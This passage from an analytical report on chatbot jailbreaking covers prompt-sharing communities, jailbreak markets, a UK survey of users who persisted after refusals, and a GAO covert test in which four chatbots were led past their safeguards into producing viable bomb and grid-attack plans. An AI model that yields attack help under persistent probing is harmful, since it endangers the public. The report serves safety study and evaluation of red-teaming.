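Sharing prompts openly also reveals little about a person's intentions. Sovereign citizens typically deny that governments have legal authority over them. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes them sharing prompts and chatbot conversations on X and Telegram and coordinating ways to get the answers they want. They collaborate much as the interviewees did, but for different purposes. The counter-terrorism centre ICCT (2024) warns more generally that ill-intentioned users keep finding new ways to jailbreak chatbots.

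Forum users can also gain status by making harmful content. ISD, which studies extremism and online abuse, examined 4chan posts about generating sexual images of people without their consent. Posters admired those who made the images, and used the term "wiz", short for wizard, 777 times. The same posters used gendered slurs for the people depicted. They were working with image tools rather than chatbots, but they rewarded skill with attention, which the interviewees also enjoyed.

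Good intentions also do not guarantee a harmless result. Inie and colleagues recall the program that Robert Tappan Morris released in 1988, reportedly just to see whether it could be done, which brought down the early internet. In a smaller case, Participant 13 did not attack a website for children's stories himself, but he explained a weakness in it to other people. They used it, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings.

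### From group chats to prompt collections

One interviewee estimated that the active community on Twitter at the end of 2022 was about a dozen people, who passed ideas around in group chats as if they were improvising comedy. Over the following year, sharing grew well beyond these chats. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on Reddit, the chat platform Discord, prompt-collection websites and two public datasets. They classed 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' tags. Three people then checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed with one another almost perfectly.

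The 9.3% figure depends partly on how Shen and colleagues collected prompts, so it is not a reliable estimate of the share of jailbreaks among all prompts in circulation. On the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, for example, they collected only posts with labels that suggested a jailbreak, so all 176 prompts from that forum count as jailbreaks. The share was much lower on websites where people posted prompts of every kind, at 4.6% on FlowGPT (405 of 8,754) and 0.6% on AIPRM (25 of 3,930). Even these figures cover only what people chose to publish, which may differ a lot from what they typed into chatbots.

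Of the 803 accounts in the collection that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once. The people behind 28 accounts worked on jailbreaks over more than 100 days and produced an average of nine each, so 3.5% of the accounts contributed about 250 prompts, or 18% of the total. The collection doesn't include people who copied a prompt and never posted anything, and they may be the largest group.

The places where people shared jailbreaks also changed. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreaks. From September, more than 75% came from websites that collect prompts. These sites mainly list prompts for people to browse, whereas forum users can discuss an attempt, joke about it and improve it together. One collection site, JailbreakChat, let users vote on how well each prompt worked, so writers could see how their prompts compared and other users could choose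 which to try.

Public jailbreak prompts did not always keep working for long. When Shen and colleagues tested a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. Inie and colleagues had also seen attacks stop working from one week to the next while they were conducting their interviews. They suggest this happened partly because the community posted openly, so developers could read the posts too.

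For *‘Grandma, tell that story about how to make napalm again’*, Heuser and Vulpius (2026) studied the main Reddit forums for ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney through an online ethnography, which examines a community through its activity on the internet. They asked how early adopters "domesticated" these unfamiliar tools, meaning how they made them part of their lives. Jailbreaking was one of three ways people did this, alongside role-play and "what if" questions. In all three, people played together just for the sake of playing.

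This can be consistent with the interviews, even though people there described games with definite targets. A chess player has a goal on every move but may play only for enjoyment. Similarly, someone may try to get a methamphetamine recipe from a chatbot as the goal of a game and have no use for it otherwise. Two studies with different methods both found play to be so important, which is encouraging, but they share a weakness. Both looked at enthusiasts who liked to show others what they had done, during the first period of public excitement about these systems.

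### The Reddit ban and the trade in jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues counted 13,500 members in r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a Reddit forum for sharing jailbreaks. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reported on 18 December 2025 that Reddit had banned the forum, which by then had more than 229,000 members, about 17 times as many. Many members may have joined only to read, but the growth suggests that interest in jailbreaking, once limited to a few enthusiasts, had become fairly common.

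In its notice, Reddit cited its Rule 8, which, according to PiunikaWeb, usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, but did not explain how the forum had interfered. PiunikaWeb also reported that X had changed its terms of service to prohibit jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and that users who broke the rule could lose their accounts. Displaced Reddit users were already moving to Discord servers and decentralised platforms.

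The ban may have hidden jailbreaking more than it reduced it. Companies and researchers could read the Reddit forum, but many Discord servers admit people only by invitation. The move also shows a difficulty with defining the activity by its openness, as Inie and colleagues do. Their definition would include a hobbyist posting a prompt on Reddit in November but not sending the same prompt to a closed group in January, even though the motive was the same.

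IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* covers a study by Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms. The study's author, Ryan Aliapoulios, told IT Brew that jailbreaking had grown from a niche interest into an ecosystem in which each platform has its own role. People discover methods on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell on Telegram. They use X for promotion that leads people to the other platforms, though Aliapoulios called this part a subjective interpretation.

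Open Measures looks for threats, particularly in fringe communities, so it was bound to find more criminals than Inie and colleagues did. The two accounts have opposite selection biases, and neither shows the ratio of playful to criminal users. The same Discord server may well contain both. IT Brew adds that little separates the two groups, because breaking a chatbot's rules can be legal.

Buyers of jailbroken chatbot access no longer need to find a forum. In August 2026, Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* described a subscription service for cybercriminals that resold jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The service had a public price list and appeared in Google's search results.

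### What copying changes

Inie and colleagues stress that getting a forbidden answer from a chatbot in 2022 was already easier than earlier kinds of hacking, because it required only ordinary language. But it usually still took some patience and imagination, and people who enjoyed using these had a reason to try that others did not. By contrast, anyone can paste in a shared prompt and see what happens.

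Copying shared prompts probably changes the mix of motives. The person who works out a prompt gets most of the pleasure of solving the puzzle. Someone who pastes it in may be curious whether it works, may want to show it to a friend, or may just want the answer. Copying therefore opens probing to casual users, who have even less at stake than the hobbyists, and to people who have a practical use for the content but would never have worked out a prompt themselves. No study has followed a shared prompt to find out who used it and why, so the size of each group is unknown.

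Better safeguards may push more people towards copying or buying jailbreaks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time UK AI Security Institute testers needed to break some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although they eventually broke every system. Hobbyists who love a challenge may welcome the extra work, but others are more likely to look for somebody else's solution or give up.

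Copying also makes the wording of a request less informative about the user. An elaborate jailbreak in a conversation log is weak evidence that the user was an expert or badly wanted the answer, because they may have just found it on a website without knowing how it works.

### Can provoking a chatbot teach people how it works?

Heuser and Vulpius describe play as a way to understand the technology. O'Neill (2025) goes further in *F*ck Around and Find Out* and proposes jailbreaking as a way to teach people who know little about AI. The paper describes work in progress and contains one anecdote and a workshop plan, but no results.

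In a 2022 experiment, people taught a simple robot to classify animals over 50 rounds. In each round, the person secretly chose one of three animals and told the robot only its category, such as "mammal", and the robot guessed which one it was. One man, Participant 5, gave the category "insect" by mistake when the animals were a pike, a lynx and an earthworm. The robot guessed the lynx. This intrigued him, so he began giving wrong categories on purpose and trying to predict how the robot would fail each time. He concluded that something was odd about the way it used the number of legs. He was right, because the researchers had accidentally given that feature too much weight.

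Participant 5 had sabotaged the lesson and found a real flaw that nobody had told him about. He found it by forming an idea about the robot's rules, predicting the next error and comparing the prediction with what happened. Someone who pastes a jailbreak from a website does none of this, so they are unlikely to learn much beyond the fact that the safeguard can fail.

A chatbot is also much harder to figure out than the robot, which had only seven categories and a few fixed features, so a careful person could trace its mistakes to a cause. When a chatbot refuses one version of a request and answers another, the difference may be due to chance rather than the wording. A novice who changes one word and gets an answer may be confident, wrongly, that the new word was the reason.

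O'Neill plans a one-day workshop in which small groups of novices play Hacc-Man against six chatbots. Before and between games, the groups would record how they think AI works, for instance by drawing it as a creature with an anatomy, and then revise their ideas based on what happened. The researchers would keep every prompt and reply and look for "signs of learning", such as a participant proposing an explanation for the system's behaviour. O'Neill does not plan to test knowledge before and after in the traditional way, so the workshop could show how people reason while they provoke a chatbot, but not whether they learn more than they would from an ordinary lesson.

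The 28 interviews give some reason to doubt that a novice would learn much from a day of trying to break chatbots. The interviewees had far more practice than that, yet many still compared what they did to magic or alchemy. Most kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. They had become good at getting results but couldn't explain them. One, who described the work as throwing things at a wall to see what sticks, valued the talk of magic because it stopped him from believing the hype about the models. A novice could plausibly learn not to believe the hype in a day.

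## A British survey of users who pressed on after a refusal

The interviews with hobbyists don't show how many ordinary people do something similar. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert surveyed a much broader group, British adults, about risky uses of chatbots, such as sharing passwords or uploading files from elsewhere. Four of the questions were about refusals. About a quarter of regular users said they had tried to get something that a chatbot had at first refused to give them.

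Grosse and Ebert recruited participants through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online research. They gave a one-minute screening questionnaire to 3,270 adults whose age, gender and ethnicity roughly matched the UK population. Of these, 1,166 (35.7%) said they used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of them completed the main survey, which took about five minutes. The researchers then removed 137 people who had failed a quality check, answered too fast or said they did not use chatbots after all. That left 906, of whom 93% used ChatGPT and 70% had a university degree.

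### Who met a refusal, and who pressed on

The first question was whether a chatbot had ever "intentionally refused an answer or a task", for instance by saying it was not allowed to answer. Of the 834 people whose answers the paper reports, 483 (57.9%) said this had never happened, 186 (22.3%) said it had happened once and 165 (19.8%) said frequently. The questionnaire had no option between "once" and "frequently", so someone who remembered two refusals could not answer accurately.

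The 351 people who remembered a refusal were then asked whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot produce what it had refused. Of these, 107 said never, 114 said once and 117 said frequently. The other 13 do not appear in the totals.

The last two groups together contain 231 people who pressed on (114 + 117). They are 27.7% of the 834 who answered the first question and 25.5% of the full sample of 906. The paper uses both bases, so it refers to "a fourth" of users in some places and 28% in another. It does not account for the other 72 people.

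Of the 351 people who remembered meeting a refusal, 231 (66%) had tried to get past at least one. This is a share of people, not of refusals, so someone who met twenty refusals and argued with one counts as having pressed on. Memory probably inflates the share, since a refusal that someone argued with is easier to remember than one they ignored.

### How many British adults is that?

If the screening sample is representative, the share of UK adults who had pressed on is the share who used chatbots weekly multiplied by the share of those users who pressed on:

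0.357 × 0.255 ≈ 0.091, or about 9%

This estimate counts everyone who used chatbots less than once a week as never having pressed on after a refusal, which by itself would make it too low. Using 27.7% instead of 25.5% gives about 10%.

The figure for weekly use is the weak point, because other surveys from 2024 found far fewer users. *What Does the Public in Six Countries Think of Generative AI in News?* (Fletcher and Nielsen, 2024) used a YouGov survey of 2,113 people in the UK that spring. According to the blogger Willison (2024), 2% of the UK sample used ChatGPT daily and another 7% weekly. The combined 9% is a quarter of the Prolific figure. Including other chatbots would raise the total, but probably not fourfold, since nearly everyone in the final Prolific sample used ChatGPT.

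Ofcom's *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025), from the UK communications regulator, found that in 2024, 31% of adults had ever used AI tools. If that is right, the share of the Prolific sample who used a chatbot every week was larger than the share of all adults who had ever used an AI tool.

People who earn money by answering surveys online probably use new software more than other people do. Some may also have counted programs other than the kind the survey meant. The screening question gave ChatGPT and Copilot as examples, but it described a chatbot as software "designed to mimic human conversation", which could include Siri or the help window on a shop's website. Some participants contacted the researchers to check what counted, and the researchers then improved the description. Even so, 43 people who had reported weekly use in the screening said in the main survey that they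 did not use chatbots.

Grosse and Ebert give an error rate of 2% for the screening sample, but that can only account for chance variation in who was sampled, not for differences between people who join a survey panel and people who don't. Fletcher and Nielsen decline to calculate a conventional margin of error for their own sample because it was not random.

With 9% of adults using chatbots weekly, the share of adults who had pressed on falls to about 2%. It would be 8% if all of Ofcom's 31% pressed on as often as the weekly users did, which is a generous assumption because occasional users have fewer chances to meet a refusal. The true figure for mid-2024 was therefore probably between 2% and 8%, or at least a million people.

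Chatbot use has grown a great deal since. Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a study for the BBC, found that 35% of UK adults used generative AI weekly, compared with Ipsos' figure of one in ten for 2023. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) found that 54% of adults used AI tools by autumn 2025. Ofcom's figure for 2024 was 31%, but a change of method makes the comparison rough. The original 9% may therefore describe a later year better than 2024, but only if newer users meet refusals and press on as often as the people surveyed did.

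### Three motives and a counting error

Grosse and Ebert asked the 231 people why they had pressed on and let them choose more than one reason. The most common reason, chosen by 129 people, was exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries, which was the option the volunteers had suggested. Fun or entertainment was chosen by 121 and obtaining the desired information by 120, so each of the three reasons applied to slightly more than half of the group.

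According to the paper, 191 people gave one of these reasons, 65 gave two and 38 gave all three. These numbers can't all be right, since they add up to 294 people and only 231 pressed on. The number who gave one reason should be 126, because the three reasons received 370 ticks in total (129 + 121 + 120) and 244 of those came from people who gave two reasons (130) or three (114).

| Listed motives chosen | People | Ticks |
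|---|---|---|
| One | 126 | 126 |
| Two | 65 | 130 |
| Three | 38 | 114 |
| None, but wrote in a reason | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 231 | 370 |

The number of people now also adds up to exactly 231. The paper's figure of 191 is the sum of 126 and 65, so it seems to include everyone who gave one or two reasons. The paper also divides the users it describes as having a single reason into groups of 83, 82 and 91. These are the three totals minus the 38 people who chose every reason, so the groups count anyone with two reasons twice.

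After the correction, 103 of the 231 people (45%) gave more than one reason, much more than the paper suggests. Some of the enthusiasts in the interviews had several motives at once, but the survey can't show whether the people surveyed did, because it asked about motives only once, however many times a person had pressed on. Someone who tried to get a rude poem for fun in March and a drug dosage for information in May would have ticked two boxes, though each attempt had one motive.

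### Men, women and people who feel confident with chatbots

Among regular users, 168 of 520 men (32%) had pressed on, compared with 60 of 380 women (16%). The difference was statistically significant. Grosse and Ebert write in their summary that "slightly more men" did so, which understates a rate twice as high. Men may be more persistent after a refusal, or they may ask for more things that chatbots refuse. These explanations can't be separated because the paper does not report how many men and women had met a refusal. The second is plausible, since many more men than women said they used chatbots in their free time out of curiosity or for entertainment.

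Overall, men's and women's motives did not differ significantly (p = 0.17). Entertainment may be an exception, as 21 of the 60 women (35%) gave it as a reason, compared with just under 60% of the men. But this was the biggest gap among several comparisons and could be due to chance, so it would need checking in a new sample.

People who rated themselves as more comfortable and proficient with chatbots were also more likely to have pressed on, though nobody tested their skill. Confidence may lead people to argue with a refusal, but getting round one could also make a person feel proficient. Age made no significant difference once the researchers had corrected for the number of statistical tests they ran.

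The researchers then tried to predict who would press on by combining all these characteristics with education, length of use and concern about privacy. They used ordinal regression, which predicts answers that have a natural order, such as never, once and frequently. The combined characteristics did not reliably predict who pressed on (p = 0.3). Characteristics with no connection to the behaviour would do at least as well by chance about 30% of the time.

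This is hard to reconcile with the large gap between men and women. Grosse and Ebert point out that some of their predictors were closely related. For example, confidence with technology and confidence with chatbots had a correlation of 0.6. Such overlap makes it hard to tell which predictor matters, but the model as a whole would normally still show a strong pattern. The model may have included only people who had met a refusal, which would shrink or remove the gap if men mainly differ from women in how often they meet refusals. Grosse and Ebert do not say who was included, so the result is poor evidence that gender is irrelevant.

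### What the questions count and what they miss

Participants had to decide for themselves whether a chatbot had refused "intentionally", and some probably counted other failures as refusals. When asked how they had noticed the refusal, 199 said the chatbot had shown its policy or terms of use and 159 said it had kept withholding the information. Another 47 said it had produced an error, which may have been an ordinary fault. Some wrote that the chatbot had told them it *could not* answer, which might mean a rule prevented it or it lacked the information.

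Researchers use the word "refusal" just as loosely. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it for replies in which a chatbot declines because it has too little information or its information conflicts, which has nothing to do with harm. Someone who rephrased a question after such a reply could truthfully have told Grosse and Ebert that they had pressed on after a refusal.

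The survey also did not ask what people had requested. The 231 could include someone who wanted bomb instructions and someone whose chatbot had mistaken a question about killing a computer process for a threat. The two people who wrote in their own reasons both seem to have met over-refusals. They were not testing the chatbot's limits but thought it was wrong to refuse. One was writing a book and had trouble getting a gory scene. The other said that the chatbot had misunderstood the request and that they were "doing nothing wrong".

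The questions also miss many people who were testing a boundary. A user who asked for a racist joke and got it, or whose jailbreak prompt from a website worked the first time, would have answered that no chatbot had ever refused them, and the survey would have asked them nothing more about the subject. Someone who only wanted to know whether a chatbot would refuse would have had no reason to continue once it did. Some of the 107 people who never pressed on may have been boundary testers of this kind.

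The survey's 25.5% can't serve as an estimate of boundary testing because it includes people with innocent requests and leaves out people who got what they asked for or were satisfied with a refusal. Nobody knows how large these groups are, so the true share could be higher or lower.

The list of motives probably shaped the answers as well. One option combined exploring capabilities with exploring boundaries, although testing what a chatbot can do is different from testing what it will agree to do. No option covered wanting to cause harm or believing that the refusal was a mistake. A fraudster and a worried parent asking about medicine could both have truthfully ticked "to obtain desired information". The survey was anonymous, which makes embarrassing answers easier to give, but "fun" and "exploring" are still comfortable motives to admit.

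### Is "exploring a new technology" a better name?

Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what they found, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" may fit better. Whether their data support this depends on what counts as exploring. Only 129 of the 231 people (56%) chose the option that mentions exploring, and at most 91 (39%) chose only that option.

The case is stronger if having fun with a chatbot also counts. Of the 120 people who wanted information, 38 ticked all three motives, so at most 82 wanted information alone. Excluding those 82 and the two who wrote in their own reasons leaves at least 147 people, or 64%, who were exploring or having fun at least some of the time. This fits Ofcom's finding that curiosity tied with work as the most common reason for using AI in 2024.

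The word "new" is more doubtful. People who had just started using chatbots were more likely than others to have pressed on, as one would expect if they were exploring. But so were the people who had used chatbots longest, and the technology was no longer so new to them. They had had more time to run into refusals, which may fully explain why more of them had pressed on.

"Exploring" also describes a user's reason, while "jailbreaking", in the broad sense that Grosse and Ebert use, describes an act. A curious employee who persuades an office chatbot to reveal colleagues' salaries causes the same leak as a malicious one. Grosse and Ebert accept this and say that companies need strong safeguards wherever a chatbot can reach sensitive data. They suggest that chatbots could have an experimental mode with looser limits where less is at stake.

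Neither name suits people who simply wanted an answer and thought the refusal was wrong. They were doing something closer to disputing a decision. Experiments suggest that people dislike going without an answer. Nahar and colleagues had 599 participants rate replies to ordinary factual questions. Participants were less satisfied with refusals than with false answers, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the true ones. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent.

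*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) also studied users' reactions and found them most negative after flat refusals and least negative after partial answers. The type of reply accounted for about 22% of the variation in participants' judgements of what a chatbot ought to do, while the asker's intent accounted for 0.04%. Both studies are about how people feel when a chatbot refuses, but neither included a question about whether they had tried again or why. No later survey seems to have repeated Grosse and Ebert's question about motives.

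## A US government test of four chatbots, and how red-teaming differs from public probing

The people in Grosse and Ebert's survey chose their own requests, and nobody checked the answers. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested chatbots more methodically. Its investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with a terrorist attack, kept trying after refusals and showed the results to experts. All four chatbots eventually supplied information that could help someone carry out an attack.

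Like a hobbyist who asks for a drug recipe, the investigators did not intend to use the answers. But they were red-teaming, which means they had a set goal, posed as adversaries and reported what they found. Some hobbyists also call themselves red-teamers, though most of them aren't accountable to anyone. A red team and a crowd of curious users can accurately measure very different failure rates for the same chatbot.

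### How GAO designed the test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked how people could misuse commercial AI in ways that would worsen national security risks and cause economic harm. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO chose one scenario for each concern after discussions with experts. The first was a homemade bomb intended to cause mass casualties, and the second was an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic damage.

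GAO identified the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 from usage statistics. It labelled the four A to D and randomly assigned two to each scenario, but did not publish which letter stands for which product. The investigators tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Each product was tested only once, so the results could not rank the companies, even for a reader who knew which product each letter stood for. If Platform A complied sooner than Platform C, the reason could be the product, the scenario or luck. Random assignment did keep the investigators from giving a chatbot the scenario where they expected it to do worst. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic still objected to the comparison between the models.

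The developers did not know about the test while it was happening. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the findings, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators used individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with ready-made prompts from published sources, all of which failed, so they improvised. They would end a test when the chatbot produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without any.

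The tests took less than 12 hours on each platform, half the time the investigators had allowed. Some news stories say that the chatbots made their plans "within 12 hours", which refers to this result and not to a time limit. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Hassan left out that caution when she said that a terrorist could walk away with a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. A professional investigator posing as a novice still knows how to pursue a line of questioning and recognise a useful answer, so a real novice might take longer or fail.

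### What the investigators got, and how experts checked it

Every platform at some point refused, removed information or suspended the account. But the investigators got past the safeguards of all four with techniques that GAO calls common. Each chatbot suggested a target and a method, and three also suggested timing.

GAO then tried to find out whether the information was reliable. It worked with experts to decide which parts it could safely check. According to Brinsa, the experts included a bomb squad commander and a specialist from an association of electric companies. The investigators also visited suggested locations. They did not build anything, and safety and time constraints kept them from checking every step. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who presented the work, told FedScoop that the experts had confirmed the explosives would detonate and the grid attack would have an effect.

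The plans contained mistakes, including roads in the wrong places, which were discovered during site visits, according to Mascaro (2026) in the Associated Press story *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*. GAO called the information "viable", meaning that someone could probably carry out a plan based on it. That is a lower standard than saying the attack would succeed, which would also depend on factors such as the weather and the police.

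On its summary page, GAO says that the information was not new, but that the chatbots combined it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Only the estimate of hours comes from the tests, because GAO ran just four and all of them used a chatbot. A comparison group using an ordinary search engine would have shown how much time the chatbots saved, which is important for judging the danger.

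Four successes in four tests is also a small sample. If such a test succeeded only 47% of the time, four in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result is a poor estimate of how often determined investigators succeed. It is much better evidence that they can succeed. A single failure is enough to show a problem with a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions, such as the ban on helping with bombs.

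Brinsa reports that one company suspended the undercover account after testing had ended, and that two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. The investigators already had the information by then, but a late suspension could still help stop a real plot if the company also alerted the police.

### The companies' responses

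All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, said it was working on safety with each release. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but Mascaro reports that the company could not verify GAO's findings. Anthropic also told GAO that it layers its safeguards because it assumes any single one can fail.

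The improvements may be real, since about seven months passed between the tests and the public release on 18 November 2026, and these products change quickly. But only a repeat of the test could show whether the same investigators would now fail.

The companies' replies included their own counts of how the chatbots responded. Walsh told FedScoop that one company had sorted the 300 or more prompts it received from GAO. About a third got harmless answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. ChatGPT failed the only test GAO gave it, but Brinsa found in OpenAI's letter that the company had reviewed 325 of the chatbot's responses and judged that three (0.9%) fell short of its current policy.

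Walsh was unimpressed by the sorting, because the investigators had got what they wanted. He has a point, since an attacker needs only one set of answers and can ignore the refusals. A plan can also be dangerous as a whole even if a reviewer would approve most of the replies behind it. The company's count is still useful for judging single messages, because someone who sends one and leaves is much more likely to get one of the many harmless replies than one of the three bad ones.

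### Covert tests and invited ones

GAO has long run covert tests, mostly of government agencies. In *Investigative Operations* (2007), GAO calls these "red team" operations, meaning that the agency gets no notice of the test. Only GAO's investigators could carry them out. If they found a significant and immediate threat to public safety, they had to stop and alert law enforcement. After a test, they briefed the organisation tested. In 2026, GAO interviewed officials from the four companies and shared its findings with them on request.

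AI companies also invite outside red teams to test their models. CyberScoop reports that when OpenAI worked with the UK AI Security Institute on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and internal policy guidance. Anthropic gave American and British government researchers access to its models at several stages of development. Rozen and Godoy report in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* that the US government later extended its programme for testing unreleased models to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft.

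Unlike GAO, invited testers can use a model without guardrails to find out what information the model can provide, separately from whether its safeguards work. The company can also fix a weakness before the public encounters it. A covert test better shows what a customer would experience, because the company cannot prepare for it or treat the testers' accounts differently.

Public probing has some of the same realism as GAO's test, since the company does not know in advance who will ask for what, but it differs in almost every other way. Prize competitions, in which organisers pay members of the public to break a model, fall between the two.

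| | GAO's test | Prize competition | Public probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | GAO, with experts | The organisers | Each user, often on a whim |
| Permission | A senator's request, but no consent from the companies | An open invitation | None, and the product's terms may forbid it |
| Persistence | Until success, or for 24 working hours | As long as the prize seems worth it | From one message to an afternoon or more |
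| Coverage | Two scenarios, four products, one test each | A few set tasks, with a great many attempts at each | Whatever interests people |
| Who judges success | Investigators and outside experts | A program or judges, under set rules | The user |
| Record | Prompts and replies, mostly unpublished | Every entry | The company's logs, and any screenshots people post |
| Who hears about it | Congress, the companies and the public, without the dangerous details | The organisers, and often other researchers | Friends or a forum, if anyone |

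### From a request to actual harm

For a chatbot's answer to hurt anyone, someone has to ask for it and persist if the chatbot refuses. The chatbot then has to give a correct answer, and someone has to act on it. GAO tested whether people who persist get an answer and whether that answer is correct. The investigators asked because it was their job and never meant to act on the answers, so their results don't show how often other people would ask or act.

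The difference between the two kinds of failure rate comes mostly from persistence. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With *p* at 1%, a person who tries once has a 1% chance. A red team that tries 300 times has a 95% chance.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100,000 people ask a chatbot how to commit some crime, that each attempt has a 1% chance of getting an answer, and that half of the answers are correct. A few of these people are would-be attackers who will act on a correct answer, and they are more common among those who keep trying.

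| Attempts per person | People | Chance of an answer | People who get one | Would-be attackers | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 19,000 | 4.9% | 931 | 19 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 63.4% | 634 | 10 | 3.17 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2.4% | 2,365 | 109 | 4.04 |

The red team would report almost certain success, while a researcher with the conversation logs would find that only 2.4% of the people who asked got an answer. The expected number of attacks is about four, which neither figure shows. Nearly four fifths of those attacks come from the 1% of people who tried 100 times, so the low average in the logs is misleading about the danger.

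That result assumes that would-be attackers persist more than other people. If they are no more persistent than anyone else, the 109 would-be attackers divide among the three groups in proportion to the groups' sizes (about 87, 21 and 1). The expected number of attacks then falls to 1.3, because only about one attacker, instead of ten, tries 100 times. The red team's 95% and the logs' 2.4% are the same in both cases, so choosing between the cases would require finding out who persists and why.

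Real attempts also vary in their chance of success, because people learn from refusals and some start out more skilled. An expert's chance per attempt is probably higher than a beginner's. The example also counts every attack as caused by the chatbot, although some attackers would have found the information elsewhere.

Some people do take the last step in the chain. ABC News mentions that, according to the authorities, gunmen used AI to plan mass shootings in Florida and Canada. It also mentions an AI company's disclosure that users in Yemen tried and failed to build missiles with its model. These cases show that some people who ask do intend to act, but nobody can calculate a rate from them without knowing how many people ask about weapons for other reasons.

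### Prize competitions

HackAPrompt, a 2023 online competition, is probably the best-known attempt to organise public probing. The organisers set increasingly difficult tasks, in most of which entrants had to make a language model print a particular phrase against its instructions. About 2,800 people submitted more than 600,000 prompts, an average of over 200 each. That average is not far below the number of prompts GAO sent to one of its chatbots, but HackAPrompt had thousands of people doing it.

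A competition like this avoids several problems with public probing. Entrants all have the same goal, so the organisers can compare their attempts. Entrants also have permission, so they have no reason to hide. The organisers keep records of failures as well as successes, which lets them work out how often attempts succeed. People who post screenshots of successful jailbreaks seldom say how many attempts came before.

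Automated scoring also limits the test, because a program can check whether a model has printed a harmless phrase but not whether a plan for an attack would work. Getting a model to print the phrase is only indirect evidence about whether it would give dangerous help, since companies train models much harder to refuse requests for bomb instructions than to avoid printing a phrase. Relevant experts could score dangerous answers, but they would be expensive, and the organisers would then have a collection of dangerous answers they had paid people to produce.

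Prizes also change who takes part and what they do. Someone who wants the money has a reason to send hundreds of small variations on a prompt that nearly worked, which someone who is merely curious would find dull. The entries therefore contain fewer distinct ideas than their number suggests, and that number can't be used to estimate how often people would try such things without a prize.

### Could public probing replace red teams?

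The first argument for relying on the public is its variety. GAO's investigators tried two scenarios, and a larger red team might try a few hundred, but any red team can test only for dangers its members think of. Members of the public bring their own languages, jobs and senses of humour. Inie and colleagues, for example, interviewed a cannabis-farm worker, whom few companies would have thought to hire for a red team.

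Public probing is also continuous. A red team's findings start to go out of date as soon as the company changes the model, as the companies pointed out to GAO. Users try the new version within hours, under ordinary conditions and at no cost to the company.

GAO's test offers a hint that openness helps. The investigators began with ready-made prompts from published work, and Brinsa reports that these failed on all four platforms. Developers may have read the same publications and trained their models against the prompts, as they may also have done with hobbyists' posts. But the prompts could also have failed because the models had improved generally.

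How often people ask about something is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Many people will ask for a methamphetamine recipe because chatbots are known for refusing to give one, but very few will ask about electrical substations. A company that relied on the public to find its chatbot's weaknesses could receive thousands of reports about methamphetamine and none about substations. A red team can start from a list of the worst outcomes and make sure that someone tests each one.

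Most people also have no reason to report what they find. Someone who gets a forbidden answer may laugh at it, send it to a friend or close the window, and a person with criminal plans would keep quiet. The company has the conversation in its logs, so in principle it does not need a report, but it does need to notice the conversation. OpenAI's reviewers passed all but three of the 325 ChatGPT responses even after they knew which account to look at and why. Those three may have been the ones that mattered, in which case the review worked. If they were not, reading logs one reply at a time can miss a plan that an outside expert would recognise.

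Checking whether an answer is correct is the hardest part of red-teaming for the public to replicate. A hobbyist who gets bomb instructions cannot easily ask a bomb squad commander to check them, and trying them out would be dangerous and probably illegal. He may report a serious failure when the chatbot has made up something useless, or dismiss a dangerous answer as nonsense. Unlike a user who posts a screenshot, GAO could consult experts, visit sites and keep the details out of its published report.

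How much a company can rely on the public to test its chatbot therefore depends on the kind of harm. Anyone can recognise a racist joke, and the many users who enjoy trying to get one are the most likely to find a new way, so a red team of a dozen would add little. For weapons and attacks on infrastructure, few people ask the right questions and fewer can judge the answers. Companies and governments need red teams for these harms, even if the public has already supplied some of the prompts the teams try first.

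## What public research logs and a classroom log contain

GAO knew what its own investigators typed, but learning what other people type requires real conversations, which AI companies rarely let outsiders read. Academic teams collected LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat by running free chatbots themselves. Both collections contain a great many requests for sexual content and very few refusals.

### Who used the free chatbots

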